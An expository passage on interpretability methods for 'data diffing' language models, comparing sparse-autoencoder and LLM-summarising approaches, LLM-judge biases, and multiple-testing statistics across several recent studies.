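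Benchmark scores are a less reliable guide to choosing an SAE than they look. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests. Two of its measures switch off selected latents and record the effect on a classifier. At some settings, both got worse as the SAE trained, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. When Chanin compared four similar SAEs, only 7 of 34 measures showed differences clearly larger than random variation, and four of those seven only measured how well the SAE reconstructs its input. On many of the other measures, the SAE that scored best changed with the random seed used in training.

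A good average label score doesn't show that an SAE's latents reflect anything the model learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a comparison in which SAEs on models with random weights got label scores similar to those of SAEs on trained models in several settings. For data diffing, a more direct test is to take texts like those one wants to compare, add a known difference to half of them, and check whether the method picks out the latent that matches it.

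### Known and unknown differences

Much of the scepticism about SAEs comes from studies in which simpler methods did as well or better. If a researcher already knows which property to look for, a classifier trained on labelled examples often detects it at least as well as an SAE. In *Position*, presented at ICML in 2026, Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that SAEs may be worse for acting on known concepts but argue that they are especially good at discovering unknown ones. For example, once an SAE has suggested that one model offers help more often than another, a researcher can check every answer for offers of help without using the SAE.

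This is a good reply to those studies, and it describes what Jiang and colleagues do. But it doesn't solve the problem of missing latents, since a gap in the dictionary matters most when nobody knows what to look for. Using several SAEs should narrow the gap. When Yan and colleagues grouped latents from five SAEs and added summaries of the games as input, the share of hypotheses that held up rose only from 90% to 94%. However, this share measures how many proposals are right, so it doesn't show how many differences the extra SAEs added.

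Flora and colleagues address the gap with a second method that doesn't depend on the dictionary. They train a small classifier on the image embeddings to tell the two collections apart and pick out the ten images most typical of each. One model captions these images, and a language model describes how the captions differ. This method was less accurate than the SAE on average, but it found some objects for which the SAE had no latent. They scored the best of five proposals by its similarity to the right answer. The score was 0.548 when all five proposals were latents, and 0.678 when three were latents and two were descriptions from the second method.

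The same combination is possible for text. A language model that reads pairs of answers can describe any difference, including one that has no latent, so adding its proposals to the SAE's would cover some of the gaps. The judge can then test both sets in the same way.

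## Checking that a proposed difference is real

Two samples of text differ by chance even when their sources don't. Suppose two models share some property equally, and a latent for it is active in half of each model's answers. With 1,000 independent answers from each model, the measured frequencies will still rarely match. The standard error gives the typical size of the gap:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}+\frac{f(1-f)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{1000}+\frac{0.25}{1000}}\approx 0.022$$

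About 9% of such latents would pass Jiang and colleagues' threshold of 0.03 by chance, because it is only 1.34 standard errors above zero. If an SAE had 1,000 latents this common, about 90 would be false leads. For rarer latents, with a frequency of 5%, the standard error is 0.010 and only about 0.1% would pass by chance.

Pairing by prompt changes the calculation. When both models answer the same prompts, a request for code will tend to activate the same latents in both answers, and prompts on which the two answers agree add nothing to the gap. Let b be the share of prompts on which the latent is active only in A's answer, and c the share on which it is active only in B's. The difference in frequency is b − c, and its standard error is

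$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If the two answers are unrelated, b and c are both 0.25 and the standard error is 0.022, as before. If the answers agree on 80% of the prompts, b and c are both 0.1, the standard error falls to 0.014, and about 1.7% of such latents pass by chance.

Keeping only the largest differences makes chance findings more likely, since a latent can rank high partly by luck. Jiang and colleagues have an LLM judge read the same answers they used to form their hypotheses. The judge can catch a wrong label but not a chance difference, because if model A's answers happen to contain more offers of help, the judge will find more of them too. Testing the hypotheses on new answers would catch both problems.

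Their threshold of one percentage point also doesn't rule out chance. With 1,000 prompts, a gap of 1.2 points could be 12 answers against none, which would almost never happen by chance, or 512 against 500, which often would.

### One text or two

Jiang and colleagues' judge reads one answer at a time, writes a few sentences of reasoning, and then outputs "yes" or "no". Its instructions are to output "no" when unsure and, for a near miss, to write a version of the answer that would have qualified, so that it has to identify what is missing. The percentage of each model's answers that get a "yes" is easy to understand and works for any number of comparisons.

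But a yes-or-no judgement misses differences of degree, much as binarising a latent does. A hypothesis such as "gives concise answers" is also hard to assess from one answer, because there is no set limit on how long a concise answer can be.

Kempf and colleagues use a judge to compare two answers to the same prompt. They don't tell it which model the hypothesis is about, and they randomize the order of the answers. Comparing answers works well for conciseness and other differences of degree, but it doesn't measure how common a property is. For example, if both models offer help equally warmly in every answer, the judge should output "neither" every time.

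The instructions also give the judge four tie-breaking rules that it must try before outputting "neither", so a slight difference between two answers can count as much as a large one.

### Frequency, accuracy and verified difference

Kempf and colleagues turn each verdict into a number J. It is 1 if the judge picks the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it picks the other model, and 0 for "neither". Over n held-out prompts, the frequency f is the share of prompts with a verdict for either model, and the accuracy is the share of those verdicts that point the right way:

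$$f=\frac{\#\{J\neq 0\}}{n},\qquad \text{acc}=\frac{\#\{J=1\}}{\#\{J\neq 0\}}$$

The verified difference is the share of prompts with J = 1 minus the share with J = −1, which works out as

$$\text{verified difference}=f\,(2\,\text{acc}-1)$$

Very different hypotheses can have the same verified difference. The first two rows of this table are an example from Kempf and colleagues, and the other three are hypotheses they tested about fine-tuned models.

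| Hypothesis | f | acc | Verified difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies rarely but always points the right way | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Always applies but barely separates the models | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice (Qwen) | 0.034 | 1.00 | 0.034 |
| Gives much shorter answers (Qwen) | 0.826 | 0.942 | 0.73 |
| Makes up facts (Gemma) | 0.265 | 0.72 | 0.12 |

The evidence is also stronger for one of the two hypotheses with a verified difference of 0.10 than for the other. With 500 prompts, the rare one has 50 verdicts, all in the right direction, which is practically impossible by chance. The common one has 275 right and 225 wrong, and chance would produce a split at least that favourable about 1.4% of the time. That would be decent evidence if it were the only hypothesis tested, but not if it is the best of forty.

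The hypothesis about harmful advice has the smallest verified difference in the table, so ranking by that difference alone would put it last, but it is probably the one a developer would most want to know about. All 17 of its verdicts are in the predicted direction, which would happen by chance with a probability of 1 in 131,072.

### How judges go wrong

These calculations treat the judge's verdicts as correct, but the order of the answers can affect the verdict. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four LLM judges compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to choose one, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the set-up. Judges of hypotheses may well do better, because which answer contains a table is a less vague question than which summary is better.

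Random ordering stops this bias from affecting the verified difference, but the bias still changes f and acc. Suppose a perfect judge would find that a hypothesis applies to 70% of prompts with an accuracy of 0.9. On the other 30%, a biased judge picks whichever answer comes first instead of "neither". Half of those verdicts go to each model, so f rises to 1 and acc falls to 0.78, while the verified difference stays at 0.56. The hypothesis looks more widespread and less reliable than it is. Judging every pair in both orders and keeping only consistent verdicts would fix this, but would take twice as many judge calls.

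Order also matters within a batch. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that when one prompt asks a judge to score several criteria, the order of the criteria changes the scores. Kempf and colleagues put up to ten hypotheses in one prompt to save money, so the verdict on one hypothesis may depend partly on the hypotheses around it. Shuffling the hypotheses for each pair of answers would at least spread this effect evenly.

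Letting the judge declare a tie leads to a different kind of mistake, where it declares a tie despite a real difference. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges compared how relevant two texts were to a search query and declared ties in roughly 24% to 45% of cases. When they chose a text, they were usually right. In a data diff, false ties would lower f but leave acc about right. The judges' stated confidence did not help identify mistakes. One model's confidence averaged 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong.

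For a judge that reads one text at a time, two error rates matter. Let r be the share of texts with the property that the judge catches, and e the share of texts without it that the judge wrongly accepts. If the true rate is θ, the measured rate is

$$m=r\,\theta+e\,(1-\theta)$$

When a property is rare, nearly all the texts lack it, so even a tiny false positive rate matters. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a property in 0.1% of texts and a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. About half of the texts the judge flags then lack the property.

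A data diff is somewhat protected, because it subtracts one measured rate from another. If the error rates are the same for both collections, then

$$m_A-m_B=(r-e)(\theta_A-\theta_B)$$

If the judge has the same error rates on both sets of texts, its errors only make the gap look smaller. For example, if it correctly flags 80% of the texts that have the property and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 7.5.

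The protection disappears when the judge's error rates differ between the two models. Suppose neither model ever shows the property, but the judge wrongly finds it in 5% of one model's answers and 10% of the other's, perhaps because the second model's answers are longer and contain more text that could be mistaken for it. The measured gap is then 5 percentage points, five times the gap that Jiang and colleagues require.

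If people label a sample of the texts, one can estimate r and e and correct the measured rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula from 1978, which in this notation is

$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{m-e}{r-e}$$

With the same r and e, measured rates of 14% and 6% become 12% and 1.3%. For data diffing, one should estimate r and e separately for each collection, because error rates that differ between collections create false gaps. This takes many labels. If 1% of texts have the property, a random sample of 200 will contain about two that do, far too few to estimate r. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small samples make the corrected figures unstable, and that diagnostics can reveal a poor judge but don't fully make up for one. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes tests that control false positives despite an imperfect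 judge, though they miss more real effects when the judge is worse.

A judge can also agree with people on almost every case and still miss the ones that matter. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, used three LLMs to check a grammar benchmark made of sentence pairs, in which only one sentence of each pair is supposed to be acceptable. For 19 of 348 English pairs, at most half of the human raters had chosen the intended sentence. When the LLMs had to choose the better sentence, they agreed with the human majority on about 94% to 95% of all pairs, slightly more often than panels of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of these doubtful pairs, while a single person caught 47%. When the LLMs rated each sentence separately, they caught 38% to 52% but also raised more false alarms.

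A majority vote of the three LLMs caught only 11%, so adding judges didn't help. The errors were also systematic. Among pairs that people had no problem with, other language models scored 18.9 points lower on those that Tang and Qu's main LLM filter flagged than on those it accepted.

Spotting a table is easier than judging grammar, so these percentages don't carry over directly, but the shared errors are still a reason to use different models as proposer and judge. Kempf and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash for both, so if it misreads sarcasm as sincerity when proposing hypotheses, it will probably do the same when checking them. Pope and colleagues use GPT-5 to propose and a Qwen model to judge. Their results depend considerably on the judge. For the model with edited facts, an average of 29 hypotheses per prompt set passed with Qwen, compared with 14 with a small Gemini model and 17 with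 GPT-5 nano.

### From scores to a list of accepted hypotheses

Pope and colleagues give the judge a hypothesis about how the two models differ, along with one held-out prompt and answer. The judge scores from 0 to 100 how well the text matches the description of model 1, rather than deciding whether the text has a property. The researchers don't tell the judge which model wrote the answer, and half the texts come from each model.

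If the hypothesis is any good, model 1's texts should get higher scores. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that this is so for a random text from each model, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{m\,n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{1}[s_i>t_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_i=t_j]\right)$$

Here, s stands for the m scores of model 1's texts, and t stands for the n scores of model 2's texts. If three texts from model 1 score 80, 60 and 40, and three from model 2 score 70, 30 and 20, model 1's text scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Only the order of the scores matters, so it doesn't matter whether the judge tends to give high scores or never goes above 80.

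The Mann-Whitney test gives a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce an AUC at least this high. If the scores contain no information about the model, the AUC is 0.5 on average, with a standard error of about 1/√(3N) for N texts in total. With 200 texts the standard error is 0.041, so an AUC of 0.60 is 2.4 standard errors above chance and has a p-value of about 0.007. The calculation assumes that the texts are independent, so the p-value will be too small if they include several answers to the same question.

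With 135 hypotheses, a p-value below 0.05 isn't enough, since about seven would get there even if none were real. Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank i with 0.05 × i/M. It finds the last rank at which the p-value is within its limit and accepts every hypothesis up to that point. Here is a made-up example with six hypotheses:

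| Rank | p-value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0083 | passes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.0167 | passes |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.0250 | passes |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.0333 | passes |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0417 | fails |
| 6 | 0.600 | 0.0500 | fails |

The p-value at rank 3 is over its limit, but that hypothesis still passes because the p-value at rank 4 is within its own limit. Without any correction, five hypotheses would pass. Under the stricter Bonferroni correction, which applies the rank 1 limit to every p-value, only one would pass.

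The procedure controls the false discovery rate, so on average at most 5% of the accepted hypotheses should be ones whose scores don't really separate the models. It allows a few false positives to find more real differences, which suits a search whose results people will follow up.

Detecting subtle differences takes many texts. The strictest limit applies when only one of 135 hypotheses is real. To pass it, a hypothesis must have an AUC of about 0.68 with 120 texts, or 0.60 with 400. Halving the smallest detectable effect takes four times as many texts, so Pope and colleagues used 80 texts per hypothesis when they expected large differences and up to 400 when they expected small ones.

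### Passing without naming the change

The 36-persona experiment shows what passing such a test means, because Pope and colleagues knew exactly what they had changed. For each persona, they tested hypotheses from the 35 contexts that were about other personas, and repeated everything four times with new prompts and answers. On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed. The mean AUC was 0.94 on held-out texts from the same context and 0.88 on texts from other contexts.

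By these measures the method was almost perfect, but only 65% of the contexts named the persona. About a third of the hypotheses therefore separated the two models reliably without describing the change that Pope and colleagues had made. The share of contexts that named the persona varied widely, even though the number of hypotheses that passed was nearly constant. That share was 88% for a persona interested in influencing the world and 10% for one opposed to LGBTQ rights, which the model was probably reluctant to adopt.

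The instructions may explain part of this, because they told the model to speak as if the opinions were its own, whichever persona it had. In one example, the original model responded to a statement about same-sex attraction by saying that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions, while the model with a Hindu persona talked about the Vedas and dharma. A hypothesis that one model speaks as an AI and the other as a person with convictions would hold for nearly any persona. Giving the original model the same instructions with a bland persona would have removed this difference.

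The 65% is an estimate based on an LLM judge's decisions about whether each hypothesis matched the persona. Two of the researchers checked 60 of these decisions. One agreed with the judge 83% of the time and the other 77%, and they agreed with each other 77% of the time, so people also find it hard to decide when a description is close enough.

A vague hypothesis can be useful to a developer who wants to know whether an edit had side effects, since it shows that something changed. But it could mislead an auditor who wants to know what somebody trained into a model.

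### Counting and reading

Some properties don't need a judge. A regular expression (a search pattern for text) can detect tables by their rows of vertical bars. Kempf and colleagues used one to measure the 13.2-point gap in tables between the two Gemini versions. On the 500 held-out prompts, the judge's frequency for the hypothesis about tables was 11.4%, with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the two results are compatible.

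Length is even easier to check, since it only requires counting tokens. The counts also measure how much shorter the fine-tuned Qwen model's answers are, which the judge's verdicts don't measure.

Pattern searches can also be wrong. A search for vertical bars can match computer code, and a search for "let me know" will miss an offer of help in other words. But these errors are predictable, easy to inspect, and unlikely to be the same ones a language model makes. When a pattern search and a language model judge give different results for a text, that text is a good one to read first.

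Looking at the raw text can also show where a difference came from. One of the largest differences that Jiang and colleagues found for GPT-OSS-120B, at 35.4 points, was that its answers contained garbled special characters. The judge confirmed that the characters were there, but its verdicts can't show whether the model produced them or a program introduced them when saving the answers. Comparing the saved files with the model's original output would settle this.

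For everything else, a person has to read some texts. Kempf and colleagues consider this essential for hypotheses with serious consequences. One quick test is to give someone the hypothesis and 20 held-out pairs of answers in random order, without the models' names, and ask which answer in each pair fits the hypothesis better. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. This also tests whether the hypothesis is clear enough for a person to use, which an LLM judge can't establish.

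### Testing every latent

Another approach is to test all of an SAE's latents directly, before anyone writes a hypothesis. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, explains why ordinary tests would produce too many false discoveries. Suppose 100 of 10,000 latents really differ between two groups of texts. Even if testing each at the 5% level found all 100, it would also flag about 495 of the other 9,900, so about 83% of the discoveries would be false.

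The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would reduce false discoveries, but its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or related in certain ways, and the dependence between latents can be complicated. Carlson instead limits the probability of making k or more false discoveries. With k = 5, that probability is at most 5% in large samples.

The method sets the threshold by simulating the results that chance alone would produce. In each simulation, it multiplies each text's deviation from the average by a random number, recalculates the test statistic for every latent, and records the fifth-largest result. After many simulations, it sets the threshold at the value that this fifth-largest result exceeds only 5% of the time. It uses the same random number for all the latents in a text, so latents that tend to occur together still do so in the simulation.

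Carlson applied this to an experiment in which some people read an expert's explanation of inflation and wrote their own the next day. The analysis covered 758 texts and 5,420 latents. The method made 162 discoveries with k = 5, compared with 106 when it allowed no false discoveries (k = 1) and 97 with the Bonferroni correction. Accepting the risk of up to four false discoveries added 56 discoveries, which seems worthwhile when people will examine the results anyway.

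Carlson also suggests placebo tests, which are easy to adapt to data diffing. If two models answered the same prompts, one can flip a coin for each prompt to decide which answer goes into which collection, then run the whole method again. Any difference it finds is false, because the answers were assigned at random.

The guarantee covers the latents but not their labels. Carlson has a language model predict from each label which held-out texts activate the latent, and counts a label as good if more than 75% of the predictions are right. This threshold is too lenient for rare latents. If a latent is active in 5% of texts, always predicting "inactive" is right 95% of the time, whatever the label. Precision and recall, which Carlson also defines, avoid this problem. If a language model merges several latents into one hypothesis, that hypothesis needs its own test.

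Sometimes the label is specific enough to check directly. In another experiment, managers and HR professionals wrote a company-wide email, some with access to ChatGPT. Three of the latents that became more common with ChatGPT were about the phrase "I hope this email finds you well", which a text search can count.

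## How the two methods compare in tests

Both methods produce sentences that a judge can test in the same way, so researchers can run both on the same texts and compare the results. Two papers have done this in detail. Jiang and colleagues found that their SAE method cost less than a language model alone and found larger differences. In February 2026, Kempf and colleagues found that an improved language-model method did about as well as the SAE method. Neel Nanda is a coauthor of both papers.

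### Recovering known differences

Jiang and colleagues first tested the methods on collections with known differences, using film descriptions sorted by genre and the chatbot answers that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 tones. GPT-5 compared the true genre or tone with the five latents whose frequency differed most between the collections. It gave a score of 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. For the language-model baseline, GPT-5 read both collections and described the main difference in one sentence.

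| | SAE | GPT-5 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Tones | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The gap on tones is negligible, since moving one of the 13 tones from "unrelated" to "related" would change the average by 0.04. GPT-5 did better on genres, perhaps partly because some of the latents' labels were vague. The leading latent for action films had a label about action plots and got full marks. The one for romance was about "will they/won't they" tropes and got half marks, and the one for musicals was about developing a creative scenario and got none. These were Goodfire's original labels, and new ones written from the film descriptions might have scored higher.

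The grading was also generous. One example in GPT-5's instructions treats "uses archaic and poetic diction" as related to being in Korean. GPT-5 also graded its own descriptions, which may have favoured the baseline. But it was instructed to use the closest match if a description listed several items, so if it received the five latents as one list, the SAE had five chances to match and the baseline had only one. The scores are good evidence that both methods can recover a large, deliberate difference, but weak evidence about which does it better.

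### Answers from real models

The next six comparisons had no known answer. Three compared one model (Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B or Gemini 2.5 Pro) with nine others. A fourth compared LLaVA-NeXT, a model that handles both images and text, with Vicuna, the chatbot it was fine-tuned from. The last two compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's ordinary answers to programming problems with its answers after a one-line statement that it was being evaluated (in one comparison) or deployed in production (in the other).

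Each method could propose up to ten hypotheses. Jiang and colleagues list all those that the judge accepted, which gives these average verified differences in percentage points, with the number of accepted hypotheses in brackets:

| Comparison | SAE | Language model, summarising | Language model, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 and nine others | 32.9 (4) | 10.7 (3) | 14.7 (5) |
| GPT-OSS-120B and nine others | 22.4 (4) | 7.1 (5) | 16.6 (5) |
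| Gemini 2.5 Pro and nine others | 26.1 (2) | 7.6 (1) | 13.1 (1) |
| LLaVA-NeXT and Vicuna | 5.9 (4) | 3.7 (6) | 3.3 (4) |
| Production line and none | 16.0 (5) | 11.9 (8) | 10.0 (10) |
| Evaluation line and none | 18.6 (6) | 8.5 (9) | 13.8 (9) |

The SAE has the highest average in every row, but a method can raise its average by leaving out smaller differences. With the production line, the SAE's five accepted hypotheses average 16.0 points and the clustering method's best five average 15.6. The clustering method also found five smaller differences, which lower its overall average but might be useful to a developer.

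When each model is compared with nine others, the SAE's lead over the clustering method is more convincing for Grok-4 than for GPT-OSS-120B. For Grok-4, the SAE's four hypotheses average 32.9 points and the clustering method's best four average 17.7. However, the SAE's two largest differences overlap, since one is about offering more help and the other is about asking for more details. For GPT-OSS-120B, one of the SAE's four hypotheses is about garbled characters that a program may have introduced when saving the answers. The other three average 18.0 points, compared with 23.8 for the clustering method's best three.

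Jiang and colleagues used two further measures. The verification rate is the share of proposed hypotheses that the judge accepts. The SAE's rate was higher in the three comparisons with many models and similar in the other three. Coverage is the share of prompts on which at least one hypothesis is true of the target's answer and of no other model's. Adding small differences doesn't lower a method's coverage. The SAE's coverage was higher with many models and similar or slightly lower with two sets of answers. Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models remain useful for simple comparisons, or when cost doesn't matter much.

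### Counting the cost in tokens

The two approaches also process very different amounts of text to generate their hypotheses:

| Comparison | SAE | Language model, summarising | Language model, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models | 3.5M tokens | 25.3M | 27.5M |
| LLaVA-NeXT and Vicuna | 0.7M | 1.7M | 1.3M |
| Evaluation and production lines | 7.4M | 15.4M | 13.3M |

The SAE method used about a seventh or an eighth as many tokens as the other method when comparing many models, and about half as many when comparing two sets of answers. Most of the difference with many models comes from reusing the stored latents. Llama read the ten models' answers once, using 2.4 million tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Flash read them again for each of the three targets. If the totals cover all three targets, as they appear to, a fourth target would add about 0.4 million tokens to the SAE method's total and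 over 8 million to either of the other totals.

Reuse can't explain the saving for LLaVA-NeXT and Vicuna, because that was a single comparison. But a language model that compares answers also has to write a list of differences for every prompt, and then it or another model has to process those lists to combine them. The SAE method needs descriptions of at most 200 latents, however many prompts there are.

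The cost of a token depends on the model. In the programming comparisons, Llama processed 6.3 million of the SAE method's 7.4 million tokens. Llama has 70 billion parameters, so running it takes several powerful chips unless somebody else hosts it. However, it only reads tokens, and because the SAE uses layer 50 of 80, a custom set-up could skip the remaining layers. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a cheap commercial model, though it costs more per token written than per token read. The clustering method's total also includes embedding tokens, which cost very little. For one small comparison, setting up Llama and its SAE could easily cost more than the tokens they save.

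These totals also leave out the tokens the judge reads. The 2,000 answers from LLaVA-NeXT and Vicuna come to about 340,000 tokens. A judge that reads all of them for each of ten hypotheses reads at least 3.4 million tokens, twice as many as the method that used the most tokens to propose the hypotheses. The proportion of tokens saved over the whole procedure is therefore much smaller than in the table.

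### A test with a stronger language-model method

Kempf and colleagues compared the SAE with their pipeline, which extracts, clusters and summarises differences. They used 1,000 WildChat prompts to propose hypotheses and another 500 to test them. They raised the SAE's limit from 10 hypotheses to 40 to bring it closer to their pipeline's output. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rephrased the SAE's hypotheses in the pipeline's style so that the wording wouldn't bias the evaluation.

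The researchers measured each hypothesis's accuracy (how often it points to the right model when it applies) and frequency (how often it applies). They also had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4 rate every hypothesis from 1 to 5 on two more subjective qualities, interestingness and abstraction, and averaged the three models' scores. Interestingness is how valuable the difference would be to a researcher or developer if it were real. Abstraction ranges from 1 for single words and punctuation marks to 5 for a model's general way of reasoning or dealing with users. A higher abstraction score isn't necessarily better, because a very abstract hypothesis can be too vague to use.

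One test case was the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. These are some of the hypotheses about the fine-tuned model, in shortened form:

| Method | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency | Interestingness | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 2.67 | 5.0 |
| Language model | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% | 1.67 | 4.0 |
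| Language model | Makes up facts | 71.3% | 39.1% | 3.33 | 5.0 |
| SAE | Gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often as a simple or overconfident solution | 96.5% | 17.2% | 4.33 | 5.0 |
| SAE | Uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions | 91.1% | 9.0% | 4.33 | 3.33 |
| SAE | Uses more pronouns that refer back, and promotes aggressive growth strategies | 82.4% | 3.4% | 3.67 | 4.0 |

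Both methods found the harmful advice. The language model described it more directly, but the SAE's best description applied to five times as many prompts and was almost as accurate. Much of that higher frequency is probably due to the SAE's description being broader, since advice can be counter-intuitive or overconfident without being dangerous. An auditor would want both descriptions, because the language model's states the danger and the SAE's adds how the bad advice tends to sound.

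The SAE's other two hypotheses each combine an important behaviour with a trivial one. The detail about connecting words isn't useful, and presumably comes from the tokens on which the latents were active. Yet the raters found the hypothesis containing it more interesting than the plain statement that the model gives dangerous advice, possibly because the instructions reward surprising and specific claims. This preference is a good reason not to rely on small differences in these ratings.

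Only the language model found that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter (68 tokens on average, against 496). The SAE method missed this even though the difference shows up on most prompts. This is probably because a latent represents something about a token and its context, and no single token shows that an answer is short. For another fine-tuned model, the SAE method did find shorter answers, through latents active where a message ends. Missing the difference in length matters less in practice because anyone can count tokens without a data diff. The SAE method also missed made-up facts, which are much harder to find by counting.

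The other main case compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods found that the preview version used tables more. The language model's hypothesis was about presenting organised information in tables, and the SAE's was about the vertical bars and hyphens that make up a table's code. The two hypotheses had similar accuracy (96.5% and 95.7%), but the language model's scored 3.0 for abstraction and the SAE's scored 1.33. Both got the lowest possible score for interestingness.

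The SAE also found the increase in mathematical notation, which the language model only implied by describing the stable version as lacking advanced formatting. The language model, in turn, found that the stable version tends to write in a continuous narrative. The SAE's hypotheses about the two Gemini versions were 72.3% accurate on average, compared with 63.4% for the language model's. Guessing would give about 50%, so quite a few of the language model's hypotheses must have barely distinguished the versions.

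Kempf and colleagues consider the methods comparable on accuracy, frequency and interestingness across all three test cases. The methods differed most clearly in abstraction, where the language model averaged 3.8 to 4.3 and the SAE 2.4 to 3.5. The judge also usually accepted a larger share of the language model's hypotheses. Barez and colleagues summarised the comparison similarly in their November 2026 survey of the field.

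### Why the two papers disagree

The number of models compared accounts for part of the disagreement. Kempf and colleagues compared only two models at a time, and Jiang and colleagues had also found that the methods differed little in verification rate and coverage in that setting. Nobody has shown that the improved language-model method would match an SAE at finding what distinguishes one model from nine others.

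The baselines also differed in quality. Jiang and colleagues' clustering method always produces ten clusters, while Kempf and colleagues' pipeline determines the number automatically and drops clusters without a clear direction. Dropping these clusters raises the acceptance rate because it removes doubtful hypotheses before they reach the judge.

Raising the SAE method's limit to 40 hypotheses may have made it look worse. With only ten, the method can merge more latents into each hypothesis and keep only the largest differences. With 40, each hypothesis draws on fewer latents, so it is more likely to be about a particular symbol or phrase, and the weaker candidates lower the acceptance rate. Running the same method with both limits would be an easy test of this, but Kempf and colleagues don't report one.

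Finally, the two papers use different criteria to judge hypotheses. Jiang and colleagues mainly reward a large verified difference. One accepted hypothesis about the evaluation line was that the answers use the word "The" to introduce a problem statement. Few developers would care about this, but its verified difference was 18.8 points, so by that measure it ranks above the hypothesis about Qwen's dangerous advice, at 3.4 points. Both groups observed that SAEs produce more specific hypotheses and language models more general ones. Jiang and colleagues treat the specificity as precision, while Kempf and colleagues treat it as a lower level of abstraction. Which description fits depends on what the reader wants to know.

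### A comparison on long transcripts

Yan and colleagues compared the approaches on much longer texts, the records of Diplomacy games played during a model's training. Each record was about 50,000 tokens long. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised every game, then combined the summaries in groups of 36. Each combined summary was about 10,000 tokens long, about 180 times shorter than the game records it covered. Claude Opus 4.5 read the combined summaries and proposed hypotheses about how the model's play had changed.

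The language model found broad changes in strategy, such as alliances against Germany, and fewer mistakes in using tools. The SAE found habits of speech that were mostly missing from the summaries, such as the Napoleonic style, ultimatums and mid-thought self-corrections.

The three developers of the system rated 90% of the language model's hypotheses as helpful, slightly more than for grouped latents. But few of these hypotheses helped the LLM judge tell early play from late play, and only 1 of 6 improved the accuracy of human volunteers, a far smaller share than for grouped latents. In both tests, the excerpts were too short to fairly test claims about strategy over a whole game. The hypothesis that helped the volunteers was about the growing focus on Germany. It raised their accuracy by 41 percentage points, perhaps because a single mention of Germany is easy to spot in an excerpt.

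### Are SAEs better at finding the unknown?

Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, meaning that nobody can say in advance which concept answers a question. Even a familiar concept like surprise can be unknown in this sense, because a researcher may not have guessed that it predicts clicks on headlines. The negative results come from tasks that start from a known concept. In one study of 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on an SAE's latents didn't beat classifiers trained directly on the model's internal state. In another, asking a language model whether a text contained a concept worked better than using the SAE.

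The first result isn't surprising, because an SAE's reconstruction loses some information. The distinction between known and unknown concepts explains why SAEs can be useful despite the negative results. But it doesn't show that they are better than a language model at finding differences, because a language model that reads pairs of answers doesn't need to be given the concept in advance either.

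Better evidence for that comes from a larger version of the test in which Jiang and colleagues planted unusual combinations of properties. This time they gave a language model 10,000 texts in ten batches of 1,000. The model detected slang texts about the rules of baseball in all ten batches when they made up 1% of the total, but in none when they made up 0.2%. It detected Croatian texts full of emojis in only one batch, even at 1%. The SAE method recovered the planted combinations in the larger collection, although its list also contained many irrelevant pairs, and a label such as "Russian" counted as a match for Croatian.

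This test suits the SAE because the language model had to find a few strange texts in a batch of a thousand. In Kempf and colleagues' test, the language model read one pair of answers at a time and found the made-up facts that the SAE had missed. The evidence so far favours SAEs for finding small, recurring details in large collections, and language models for finding behaviour that only becomes clear from reading a whole answer.

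### Choosing a method

For a comparison of two models, the language model is a sensible place to start because it needs no special equipment. The SAE becomes more attractive with each further comparison of the same texts. If a mistake would be serious, it makes sense to run both methods and give all the hypotheses to one judge, because each has found real differences that the other missed. Kempf and colleagues also suggest a hybrid, in which an SAE detects the differences and a language model summarises them.

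People with access to the models' token probabilities have other options. Kempf and colleagues tried one that gives both models the same text and looks for tokens where their predictions diverge most. Each position gets the score

$$\text{score}=\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{H_1+H_2}$$

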